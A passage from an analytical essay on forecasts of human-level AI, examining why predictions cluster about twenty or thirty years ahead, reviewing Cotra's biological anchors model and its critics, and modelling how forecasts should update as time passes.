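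A proper test of anchoring would be easy to add to an existing survey. Half of the researchers, chosen at random, would first say whether they expected human-level AI before or after 2035, and the other half would do the same for 2075. Everyone would then give the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Psychologists measure the strength of an anchor by dividing the difference between the two groups' median answers by the difference between the numbers they saw. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the strength was (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 36%. An equally strong effect on AI forecasts would put the two groups' medians about 15 years apart. AI researchers might well be less suggestible about their own field than students are about the United Nations. Even a large effect would show only that a number can influence researchers' forecasts, not that "twenty years"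 had influenced the people who made public predictions.

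## Why might forecasters settle on about twenty years?

Forecasts could cluster about twenty years ahead even if nobody was anchored to the phrase "twenty years". Forecasters might choose that distance because it suits their careers, because they hope to live to see human-level AI, or because it sounds sensible when they have no idea. The cluster could also form without any preference for twenty years, if people who expect a longer wait tend to keep quiet or if many published forecasts repeat a few earlier ones.

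### Credit without refutation

Armstrong and Sotala report a common explanation: predicting human-level AI in about twenty years is good for a forecaster's reputation. A researcher who says it is 15 to 25 years away gets credit for working on something that will matter, and nobody can prove her wrong before her career ends.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. It is near enough to attract attention, and it may be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, which limits the damage to her reputation if she is wrong. He also gave a reason that could persuade even a forecaster with no reputation at stake. Most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, he argued, and those that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes.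 Anyone who predicts AI in ten years should therefore be able to point to something that nearly works, while a twenty-year prediction leaves time for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine.

Armstrong and Sotala counted the cluster as evidence for the reputation account. But every explanation of the cluster fits it, so the cluster isn't evidence for any one of them over the others. Surveys are a better test, because the answers are usually anonymous and respondents have little reputation to gain or lose. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher who had to give a number of years still put a 50% chance of human-level AI twenty years ahead, while the median for those who gave probabilities was forty years. A wish for credit would not explain this difference, because it would not depend on the format of the question.

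Also, only some forecasters would retire before a twenty-year prediction came due. A 45-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would, but a 30-year-old with the same plan would have to predict 35 years ahead. Simon was in his mid-forties when he made his prediction for 1980, and he was still an active researcher when that year passed.

It isn't clear that twenty years is the most self-serving answer. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book that Grace led, one participant asked what date a forecaster with no regard for the truth would choose, but worried that it would be tempting to invent an incentive to explain whatever dates people gave. Another compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, for whom five years is a long-term forecast. Several wrong forecasts rarely hurt an economist's career much, and economists can point to the ones that came true,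 so they benefit from making many short-term forecasts. If AI forecasters had the same incentives, they would say "five years" more often than "twenty".

Concern for reputation can also lead forecasters to give later dates. The same discussion cites Nilsson, one of Kruel's interviewees, as saying that AI researchers remember the field's failed predictions and try hard to stay respectable, for instance by concentrating on AI for narrow tasks. That would help explain why so few of them named a date in the 1970s and 1980s. Concern for reputation probably affects what people say in public, but it could lead them to predict a short wait, predict a long one or make no prediction, and there is no good evidence that it leads them to choose twenty years in particular.

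### Hope of survival

According to the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named the law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on the blog The Technium, and traced it to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They thought a superhuman AI could quickly make this possible, so they only had to live until someone built one. Maes noticed that the dates they expected fell shortly before they were likely to die.

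Maes presented the idea in a talk in Austria in 1993. Kelly quotes a summary by her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, who wrote that she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading. She compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn 70, and the dates matched for every person. But Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data, so nobody can check the result.

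The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope and thought it applied to other technologies too. With a researcher's help, Kelly then collected predictions of the singularity and found that half of the forecasters expected it before their deaths, assuming they lived to 100. Even with that generous assumption, the result is much weaker than what Maes reported.

Kelly's wording of the law is also weaker than Maes's observation, since it requires only that most favourable predictions fall before the forecaster's death. A 45-year-old who expects to live to 80 satisfies it with any forecast under 35 years, even one she worked out carefully. Besides the fear of death, Kelly suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they tend to place whatever they can imagine before then.

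Some famous predictions seem to fit the stricter version. Vinge turned 79 in 2023, when his "within thirty years" prediction ran out. Moravec will turn 80 in 2028 and Kurzweil 81 in 2029. But Simon turned 64 in 1980, and Turing would have turned 88 in 2000.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strict version on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine would have fallen that close, and the chance of 12 or more would have been about one in five. Some of the real dates were more than thirty years from the expected death, so the expected number should be a little lower than nine, but 12 is still far from the match that Maes reported.

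In its edited version of the data, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If everyone had predicted the year of their own 80th birthday, the wait would fall by one year for each year of age, and the correlation would be −1. Even so, the forecast for the year 3012 could be hiding a strong relationship. Suppose 59 people, whose ages average 45 with a standard deviation of 15, all predict the year they turn 80, and a sixtieth person, also 45, predicts a wait of 1,000 years. The correlation is −1 for the 59 people and only −0.12 for all 60. If AI Impacts included the forecast for 3012, its correlation is very weak evidence, and the count of 12 out of 55 is better evidence.

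The same caution applies to using the correlation to test the reputation account. Older forecasters have less of their careers left, so they could safely name nearer dates, and a reliable correlation near zero would suggest that they don't do so.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the law could still hold for mind uploading and the singularity. If people's dates reflect a hope of avoiding death, the effect should be strongest for technologies that might save them fairly directly, and human-level AI does not seem to be one. This could reasonably reconcile Maes's result with the later data. But by Kelly's account, her colleagues expected AI to save them, with uploading as the second step, so forecasters with the same hope should show the effect for AI too.

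AI Impacts also took the law's failure as evidence against wishful thinking more generally. It also proposed testing whether people who think human-level AI would be good for society expect it sooner.

Even if the law were true, it would explain a cluster at twenty years only if most forecasters were about sixty, because thirty-year-olds would predict human-level AI in fifty years.

### What to say when you don't know

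Muehlhauser suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive generally place it 10 to 50 years away. If they see no clear path to it, ten years feels like the soonest reasonable date. More than fifty feels overconfident unless they have specific obstacles in mind.

The midpoint between 10 and 50 years is 30, the figure in Platt's law. If people think about long waits in ratios, the middle is about 22 years, because 22 is about 2.2 times 10 and 50 is about 2.2 times 22. So a person who felt only that ten years was too soon and fifty too late could arrive at about 20 or 30 years without having heard either figure.

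The range moves forward with the calendar. In 1990 it ran from 2000 to 2040, and in 2010 from 2020 to 2060. Forecasts would therefore stay about the same number of years ahead as long as people remained ignorant, and experts would do no better than anyone else. The same should be true of other technologies. Muehlhauser proposed collecting old forecasts of intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers to test this, but he left that work to others.

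One way to rule out an early date is to list what current systems cannot do, such as planning at several levels or remembering things for a long time, and then guess the shortest time in which researchers could fix it all. Muehlhauser's example of such a guess was "at least" twenty years. He used this kind of reasoning when he confidently ruled out human-level AI within ten years, but he had not seen anyone base such a guess on much more than gut feeling.

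The upper limit fits the surveys less well. In Michie's 1972 poll, 42% of respondents expected a wait of more than fifty years. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, 82% said it would take more than fifty years or never happen. These respondents may have had specific obstacles in mind, which Muehlhauser's suggestion allows for, but clearly not all of them were reluctant to go beyond fifty years. Muehlhauser's own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years.

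Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* describes a related explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argues that people think about the near future in detail and notice the practical difficulties, but think about the distant future in simple, abstract terms and feel more confident as a result. A forecast for several decades ahead would then be easy to make because forecasters overlook the difficulties. This might explain why people avoid very near dates, but it does not explain why they would prefer twenty years to sixty.

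In private conversations, Muehlhauser could occasionally identify why he and someone else disagreed about timelines, such as how much to infer from the field's failed predictions or how to extrapolate from decades in which AI had received little money. Sometimes he seemed to change the other person's mind on that point, but their overall date rarely moved. He suspected that the reasons they had discussed had never determined the date, and that this might be true of his own forecasts too. A few conversations are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect if people started with a date that felt right and found reasons for it afterwards.

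### Who speaks up

Published forecasts can also cluster because of who publishes them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect too many early dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to worry and write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. People also like to state beliefs that others don't share, although this should favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

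The people who collect predictions can make the problem worse. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the original collection counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. It also contained several forecasts of seventy years from a group who apparently had to say whether AI would come within seventy years, much later or never. The collectors recorded only the first answer as a prediction, so the question largely determined the result.

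AI Impacts tried to correct such errors, but it could not correct for predictions that were never written down. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to, so a search will miss their predictions.

In principle, selection alone could keep the typical published forecast at twenty years. In a simple example, equal numbers of people expect waits of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, and their chance of publishing is inversely proportional to the wait they expect, so someone who expects 10 years is twice as likely to publish as someone who expects 20. The median private forecast is 55 years, but just over half of the published ones are for 10 or 20 years, so the published median is 20. If the next generation has the same range of opinions,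 its published median will be 20 as well.

AI Impacts estimated the real effect by comparing the median years in public statements with those from surveys of similar people. It gave a range when it could not match a survey to a single group.

| Survey | Median in similar public statements | Median in the survey | Difference in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
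| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Conference on the impacts of AGI | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
| AI@50 conference | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within the range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements. The four exact differences average almost ten years, but the largest, 23 years, is doubtful. It comes from comparing Bainbridge's survey of technology specialists with a median of 2062 for statements by people outside AI and futurism, which AI Impacts possibly got by combining old and recent predictions. Its median for that group's predictions since 2000 is 2101, which would make the survey 16 years earlier than the statements. Kruel's interviews are a poor comparison too, because AI Impacts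 counted them both as statements and as a survey. That leaves AGI-09, with a difference of seven years. People who expect human-level AI early probably do speak up more, but the effect seems far smaller than the 35 years in the imaginary example, and too small to turn a typical belief of fifty years into a published forecast of twenty.

People who expect human-level AI soon may sometimes be less willing to say so. In the survey for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts estimated the chance that someone would create a computer system capable of subjective experience by 2040, and then guessed the median answer of others in their field. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their own median answer was 50%. Social or professional pressure may discourage people from expressing such views, which makes the views seem rarer than they are. The gap could also arise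 because people who expected such systems soon were more likely to take part in the survey.

Comparing statements with surveys also cannot reveal a bias that both share. Optimists are more likely to join the field, and 80% of the surveys recorded in AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts argued that this bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' median dates, and could be much smaller if those gaps come partly from differences in knowledge of the field.

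### Forecasters who read each other

In what economists call an "information cascade", people adopt an opinion because others seem to hold it, and still others then follow them. Convergence Analysis considered whether this might explain why recent forecasts are similar, with more than a third giving a median 20 to 40 years ahead. It warned that independent forecasts are extremely difficult to tell from repetitions.

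Learning from other forecasters is sensible if they know something, but copying distorts forecasts when people count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that Ana's evidence points to a wait of 20 years, Ben's to 40 and Cara's to 60, and that their evidence is equally good. If they shared it, they should all say 40. Instead, Ana says 20, and Ben averages her answer with his own evidence and says 30. Cara assumes that Ana and Ben reached their answers independently, so she averages 20, 30 and 60 and says about 37. Ana's evidence now makes up half of Cara's answer instead of a third, because it was already part of Ben's. If more people join and do what Cara did, Ana's evidence will still make up half of every new forecast.

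Cara would have reached the right answer if Ben had explained where his 30 came from. The online forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends doing this. Its author suspected that only a small fraction of the people who reported dates had tried to form their own view, and that everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people.

Copying also makes a group of forecasters look better informed than it is. If the correlation between any two of n forecasts is ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. The average of ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore less reliable than the average of two independent ones. A correlation of just 0.04 would make the 83 predictions of 75 years or less in the original collection equivalent to about twenty independent ones.

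People who answer expert surveys or bet in prediction markets can read about models based on computing power, so the three methods are at least partly connected, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does describe them as independent, and treats their movement in the same direction as a stronger signal for that reason.

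There is little direct evidence that forecasters copy earlier estimates. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, one participant based an estimate for 2030 on a published figure of 0.1% from the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. They had chosen that figure to be generous to sceptics and wrote that the real chance was much higher. The participant treated it as a lower bound but then used it as the estimate. Another participant cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey as a source.

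The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides more indirect evidence. According to Convergence Analysis, the median AI specialist gave a 46% chance that AGI would exist by 2050, the median specialist in existential risk gave 48%, and superforecasters gave 21%. The two groups of specialists may have agreed because they had read the same arguments, but they may also have known something that the superforecasters didn't.

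In the older data, copying explains the futurists' predictions better than the AI researchers'. The futurists' median date stayed at about 2030, as we would expect if a small group had copied a date from each other, although the date could also have stayed the same because they all extrapolated from computer hardware. The AI researchers' later predictions gave later dates that were also further ahead, so they don't seem to have been repeating either the same year or the same number of years.

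Copying differs from anchoring because the person who copies believes the number is informative. Cara gives too much weight to Ana's evidence because she doesn't know that Ben has already used it. She would be anchored if she knew that a published date was based on no evidence and still kept her own forecast too close to it, as people did with the number from the wheel of fortune.

None of the five explanations requires anchoring, although two of them leave room for it.

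| Explanation | Does it involve anchoring? | How well does it fit the data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | No. The forecaster picks a convenient date. | Poorly. "Twenty years" also appears in surveys, where little reputation is at stake. |
| Hope of survival | No. The date follows from a wish. | Poorly for human-level AI, possibly better for mind uploading. |
| Default under ignorance | Only if the forecaster starts from a number, such as ten years, and adjusts too little. | Fairly well for public predictions, less well for surveys with many answers beyond fifty years. |
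| Selection | No. It affects which beliefs become public. | Partly. Public dates seem to be up to a decade earlier than survey dates. |
| Copying | Only if the forecaster stays close to a number that she knows is uninformative. | Well for the futurists, but nobody has measured how common it is. |

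## Do detailed forecasting models avoid the pattern?

A forecaster who is asked for a date can give a number that feels right. That should be harder with a model that calculates the date from measurable quantities, such as the price of computing. But someone has to choose the model's inputs, and if several values are defensible for each, a habitual answer can influence the choice. The best-documented test case is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which estimated that "transformative AI" would arrive about thirty years later.

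### Platt's law

Thirty years was an awkward result because it matched an old joke known as Platt's law. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) states the law as "any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years out" from the date of the forecast.

Platt may have meant something slightly different. As Vinge reported the remark, Platt said that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A later reprint of Vinge's essay credits the remark to a private communication. Vinge's own forecast also covered the next thirty years, so the two figures were easy to conflate. Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge chose his headline figure as a joke at his own expense, but concedes that only Vinge could confirm it.

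The law describes forecasts like Cotra's only roughly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists a series of predictions based on the computing power of the brain. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both named the late 2020s, a little under thirty years ahead. Moravec's 1999 forecast was 41 years ahead. For his 1988 forecast, the list and Yudkowsky both use the hardware date of 2010 instead of 2028. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected to this. The choice matters to his argument because Moravec is his main example of a biological forecast that failed, and 2028 has not yet arrived.

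### How the model works

Cotra asked when an AI project could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite human-level AI, but the blogger Scott Alexander thought such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a person (*Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

Cotra called her method "biological anchors", meaning quantities from biology that serve as reference points, such as the amount of computation a brain performs. The term is unrelated to anchoring bias.

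Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra made six estimates. The lowest assumes it would take as much as a human brain performs while growing up. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to mature, which gives 10²⁴ operations. The highest assumes it would take as much as all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at any moment, each performing about 10⁵ operations per second, as a nematode worm does. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations.

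Three more estimates assume a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, that does as much computing as a brain. The experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the network is up to about 17 minutes in one estimate, 12 days in another and 32 years in the third. The sixth estimate assumes a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

The table shows Alexander's simple version of each estimate beside the median after Cotra's adjustments. The medians come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

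| Reference quantity | Simple estimate (operations) | Adjusted median | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, up to 17 minutes | 10³⁰ | 10³² | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, up to 12 days | 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, up to 32 years | 10³⁶ | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome-sized network | 10³³ | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

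The weights, as Alexander lists them, are Cotra's judgments of how plausible each estimate is. Epoch AI instead lists 15% for the 17-minute network and 20% for the 32-year one. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that three trends would make the training affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

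The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra reported the median as 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, as Epoch AI explains. This is a rare documented case of a forecaster rounding a calculated date. The rounding also changed the median from 32 years ahead to exactly 30.

### Room for a habit

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the method itself. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought that they use computation just as differently, and that the amount a brain needs is therefore no guide to the amount an AI will need.

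Yudkowsky also objected to the thirty-year forecast. In his essay, which is an imaginary dialogue, the character who represents Open Philanthropy explains the assumption about algorithms. Yudkowsky's own character replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model produce thirty years so exactly.

Such tuning need not be deliberate. Suppose a modeller's first calculation gives 2090. That seems late, so she rechecks her inputs, finds one that was rather pessimistic, and corrects it. The next calculation gives 2050, which seems sensible, so she stops checking. The correction may be reasonable, but she only looked for mistakes while the answer felt wrong, and her sense of what feels wrong came from forecasts she had already heard.

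Yudkowsky also suggested why thirty years might feel like the modest answer. One of his characters argues that a median of more than thirty years is overconfident because it implies that AI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and that a shorter median is overconfident because it implies that AI probably will. The same argument would justify a median of ten years or a hundred equally well.

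Commenters disagreed about how seriously to take the charge of tuning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, read it as a claim that hidden biases had chosen the parameters. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, thought it was a quip, and that the essay's main argument would hold even if nobody had ever predicted that AI was thirty years away. Shimi is right about the argument from energy and computation, which doesn't depend on Platt's law. But that argument cannot explain why the answer came out at thirty years instead of ten or sixty.

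Alexander wrote a parody to show how easily such a calculation can be steered. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so he works out when ships will be as big as the moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship length had been doubling every 15 years. He rounds this up to 18 years and takes the moon to be 350,000 metres across, a tenth of its real diameter. Ships therefore need 10.8 more doublings, so he predicts spaceships in 2052.

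If the scientist had kept the doubling time of 15 years, his answer would have been 2020. With a doubling time of 18 years and the moon's real size, it would have been 2112, so choices that look like minor details can together move the forecast by 92 years.

### Why the estimates agreed on 2050

Cotra's six estimates differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁷, yet Alexander noticed that four of them gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Medians from expert surveys and a forecasting site fell in the same range. Alexander wrote that an optimist would compare this agreement to the hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, which all reach the same result because it is true. A pessimist, he wrote, would suspect that everyone had adjusted their numbers until the date sounded right.

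The agreement among the six estimates has a more mundane explanation. "Within twenty years of 2050" covers forty years, and with exponential growth, enormous differences in computation become modest differences in time. While all three of Cotra's trends continue, the amount of training a project can afford, counting better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.6 years. Once budgets reach their limit, a tenfold increase takes about four years. A thousandfold higher estimate therefore delays the date by only eight to twelve years. Between 2030 and 2070, the affordable amount would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ if the trends continued, so even very different estimates would fall in that period.

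The six estimates agree mostly because they share the same growth rates. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence either that 2050 is right or that Cotra tuned each estimate to reach it.

Alexander also tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He gave more weight to the childhood estimate, cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.5 years and that the price of computation would halve every 3.5 years. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

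Some of Alexander's changes cancelled each other out, so this stability is less reassuring than it looks. Under Cotra's assumptions, better algorithms and falling prices together make training about 1.7 times cheaper each year. Alexander's faster algorithmic progress alone would have raised that to 2.1, and his slower fall in prices alone would have reduced it to 1.6. Together, the two changes make it 1.9. To find out which inputs matter, he would have had to change them one at a time, or all in the same direction.

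Cotra did the latter. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists her model's estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones. This is a wide range that leaves plenty of room for the user's expectations to affect the forecast. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her 2020 post announcing the work, Cotra warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well".

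### Karnofsky's defence

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) denied that the biological anchors model automatically produces a forecast of thirty years. His own median was forty years, and he knew several people who interpreted the same analysis as pointing to fifteen years or less.

Careful people have started from the same analysis and reached forecasts of anything from fifteen to forty years. The model therefore does not have thirty years built into it, but the range strengthens the suspicion that much of the answer comes from the user. Kokotajlo, for example, said that he discarded the six estimates and entered his own distribution for the amount of computation required. The model then usefully converted his opinion about computation into a date, but it could not test whether that opinion was right.

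Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to move their forecasts later than the analysis alone suggested, because they thought a claim that AI would come soon carried a burden of proof. Cotra also had to judge whether her median was too late, because someone could find a cheaper route to transformative AI before the brute-force one became affordable, or too early, because data or testing could delay a project even if it had enough computation. She treated the median as a central estimate, and admitted that this meant mentally combining "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". A familiar date could easily influence a judgment like that without anyone noticing, even the person making it.

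Karnofsky also thought it would have been fairer for Yudkowsky to make a milder complaint, that Cotra's answer fell in the same "few decades" range as most earlier forecasts. He did not find that damning, because by his own estimate of about 2060, and even more by Yudkowsky's sooner date, "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades.

How accurate the old forecasts were depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, everyone who said "thirty years" between 2000 and 2020 was within ten years of the right date. If it arrives in 2060, someone who said "thirty years" in 1990 was forty years too early. The defence also judges old forecasts by a new one, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts the new one.

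### Fitting a line

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether Platt's law fits the record. The dispute began when Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, drew the law as a line on AI Impacts' chart of past predictions. Judging by eye, he called it "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards of a half-joking law. Another commenter thought the data were at best partly adequate, and only from 1994 onwards, and put the median wait since then at about 35 years. Karnofsky replied that a properly fitted line would be some way from Platt's and would imply a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020.

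Barnett then fitted a regression line, using ordinary least squares to predict the forecast year from the year the forecast was made. He conceded that the result did not look great for Platt's law and that Karnofsky was right about 2020. But when he removed every prediction for a year after 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, the new line looked much closer to the law, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. He posted charts of both lines but did not state their slopes.

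The two results differ because least squares minimises the squared distances between the line and the points, so a point ten times as far away counts a hundred times as much. Suppose that one person in each year from 1955 to 2014 predicted that AI would arrive in exactly thirty years. The fitted line has a slope of 1, which matches Platt's law. Adding a single forecast made in 2012 for the year 3012, the most distant date in AI Impacts' collection, raises the slope to 2.4. The line then gives an arrival date of about 2115 for a forecast made in 2020.

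Deleting the distant dates creates the opposite problem. With a cutoff at 2100, a prediction made in 1960 could involve a wait of up to 140 years, but one made in 2010 could involve only 90. The cutoff therefore removes more of the long waits from recent decades, which lowers the slope and makes recent forecasters seem to expect shorter waits than they did. Median regression would be a better method. It minimises the absolute distances from the line instead of their squares, so it can keep the distant dates without letting them distort the slope. In the imaginary example, it leaves the slope at exactly 1. Barnett mentioned that more robust methods existed, but did not use one.

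Two weaker versions of the law seemed roughly true to Alexander: that the average predicted date had moved one year later per year since 1960, though not obviously since 1980, and that forecasts tend to be about thirty years ahead. But any collection of forecasts has some typical wait. In this collection it was 25 years, while Cotra's was 32, and he could not decide whether the seven-year difference meant that her forecast avoided the pattern. The question can't be settled from Platt's law either, because nobody has said how close to thirty years a forecast must be to fit it.

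### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander checked the model's inputs against newer data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had been fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she had left out the growing length of training runs. Her big mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement.

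The biological quantities, which had attracted most of the criticism, had little effect on the model's dates. Alexander found that the highest and lowest estimates offset each other, and that the dates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible estimate, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a simple benchmark. Later research indicated instead that progress is faster on difficult tasks, where many improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers would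 want to shorten the halving time instead.

A simplified version of the model shows how much depended on this choice. It replaces the six estimates with a single training requirement, set so that it is met in 2052 under Cotra's assumptions. Only the speed of algorithmic progress changes. Prices and budgets follow her trends, with budgets reaching their limit in about 2041.

| Assumption about algorithms | Gain in efficiency per year | Year the requirement is met | Years from 2020 |
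| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's, halving every 2.5 years | 32% | 2052 | 32 |
| Image recognition study, halving every 16 months | 68% | 2043 | 23 |
| Measured later for leading AI systems | 200% | 2035 | 15 |

More detailed work gives similar results. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. Alexander reports that the date moved to 2030 when John Crox replaced the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements.

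The 2050 result therefore rested largely on an input that Cotra had set by judgment, and the judgment was wrong. A habitual answer could have influenced it, as Yudkowsky suspected, but the error alone doesn't show that one did. Cotra gave reasons for her adjustment, and she made another that brought the date forward, assuming that computing prices would halve every two and a half years when they had recently been taking three or four. Using the study's figure unadjusted would also have raised suspicion, because it would have given a wait of 23 years, inside the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found so common.

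Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, though not for the reason he stressed. He expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander saw no such approach by early 2026 and thought most progress had come from the growth in computation and efficiency that Cotra set out to measure.

The model was easier to correct than a bare estimate of "thirty years" because Cotra had published each input. Other people could find the faulty one and replace it, which moved the date by about two decades. Her own median had already moved to 2040 by 2022, only eighteen years ahead.

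The model's forecast was also too precise, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. A few years earlier, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified a likely cause, which was that Cotra had used single values for the trends in prices and algorithms where she could have used ranges. Ranges would have made the forecast less precise and shown which inputs mattered most. If a modeller also wrote the ranges down before calculating any date, a familiar answer would be much less likely to influence them.

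## Can a forecast that keeps receding be reasonable?

Someone who said "twenty years" in 1990 and again in 2010 could have been reasonable both times, because some reasonable probability distributions for the date of AI "look the same after seeing time pass", as AI Impacts put it. AI Impacts still treated similar forecasts from different decades as some evidence that forecasters ignore what happens around them, since at the very least time has passed, but it thought this evidence was weaker than it may seem. Whether it is reasonable to keep predicting twenty years depends mostly on how sure the forecaster was at the start about how hard the problem is.

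### A known chance each year

Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. On average you need twenty rolls. If the first fifty fail, you still need twenty more on average, because past rolls don't affect later ones. A reader who made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* saw nothing wrong with a player expecting twenty more rolls even just before the one that succeeds.

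Human-level AI would behave like the die if it depended on one insight that had the same chance of arriving each year. Call the hazard rate λ. The chance that the insight has not arrived after t years is e^(−λt), and the median wait is the value of t that makes this one half:

e^(−λt) = 1/2, so t = ln 2 ÷ λ ≈ 0.693 ÷ λ

A rate of about 3.5% a year gives a median wait of twenty years. If T years pass without the insight, the chance of waiting at least t more years is e^(−λ(T + t)) ÷ e^(−λT), which is still e^(−λt). T cancels out, so the median wait is still twenty years and the slope is 1.

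The longer AI takes to arrive, the more the wait should surprise a forecaster who always puts the median twenty years away. Sixty years is three median waits, so this forecaster gave sixty years without AI a chance of (1/2)³, or one in eight. A colleague who put the chance of AI arriving at 1% a year would have given the same wait a 55% chance. The wait therefore favours the colleague's estimate by more than four to one.

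If the forecaster had begun in 1956 with 80% confidence in the 3.5% rate and 20% in the 1% rate, she should have been only 48% confident in the higher rate by 2016. She could reasonably keep saying "twenty years" only if she had practically ruled out the lower rate from the start, and nothing known about AI in 1956 seems to justify that.

### An unknown chance

A more realistic forecaster doesn't know λ. We can describe her uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Her average estimate of the rate is a ÷ b. For a given average, a larger a means she is more certain.

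After T years without AI, she multiplies each rate's weight by e^(−λT), the chance that AI would not arrive in T years at that rate. This gives λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ), the original formula with b + T in place of b. High rates lose the most weight because they make such a long wait less likely.

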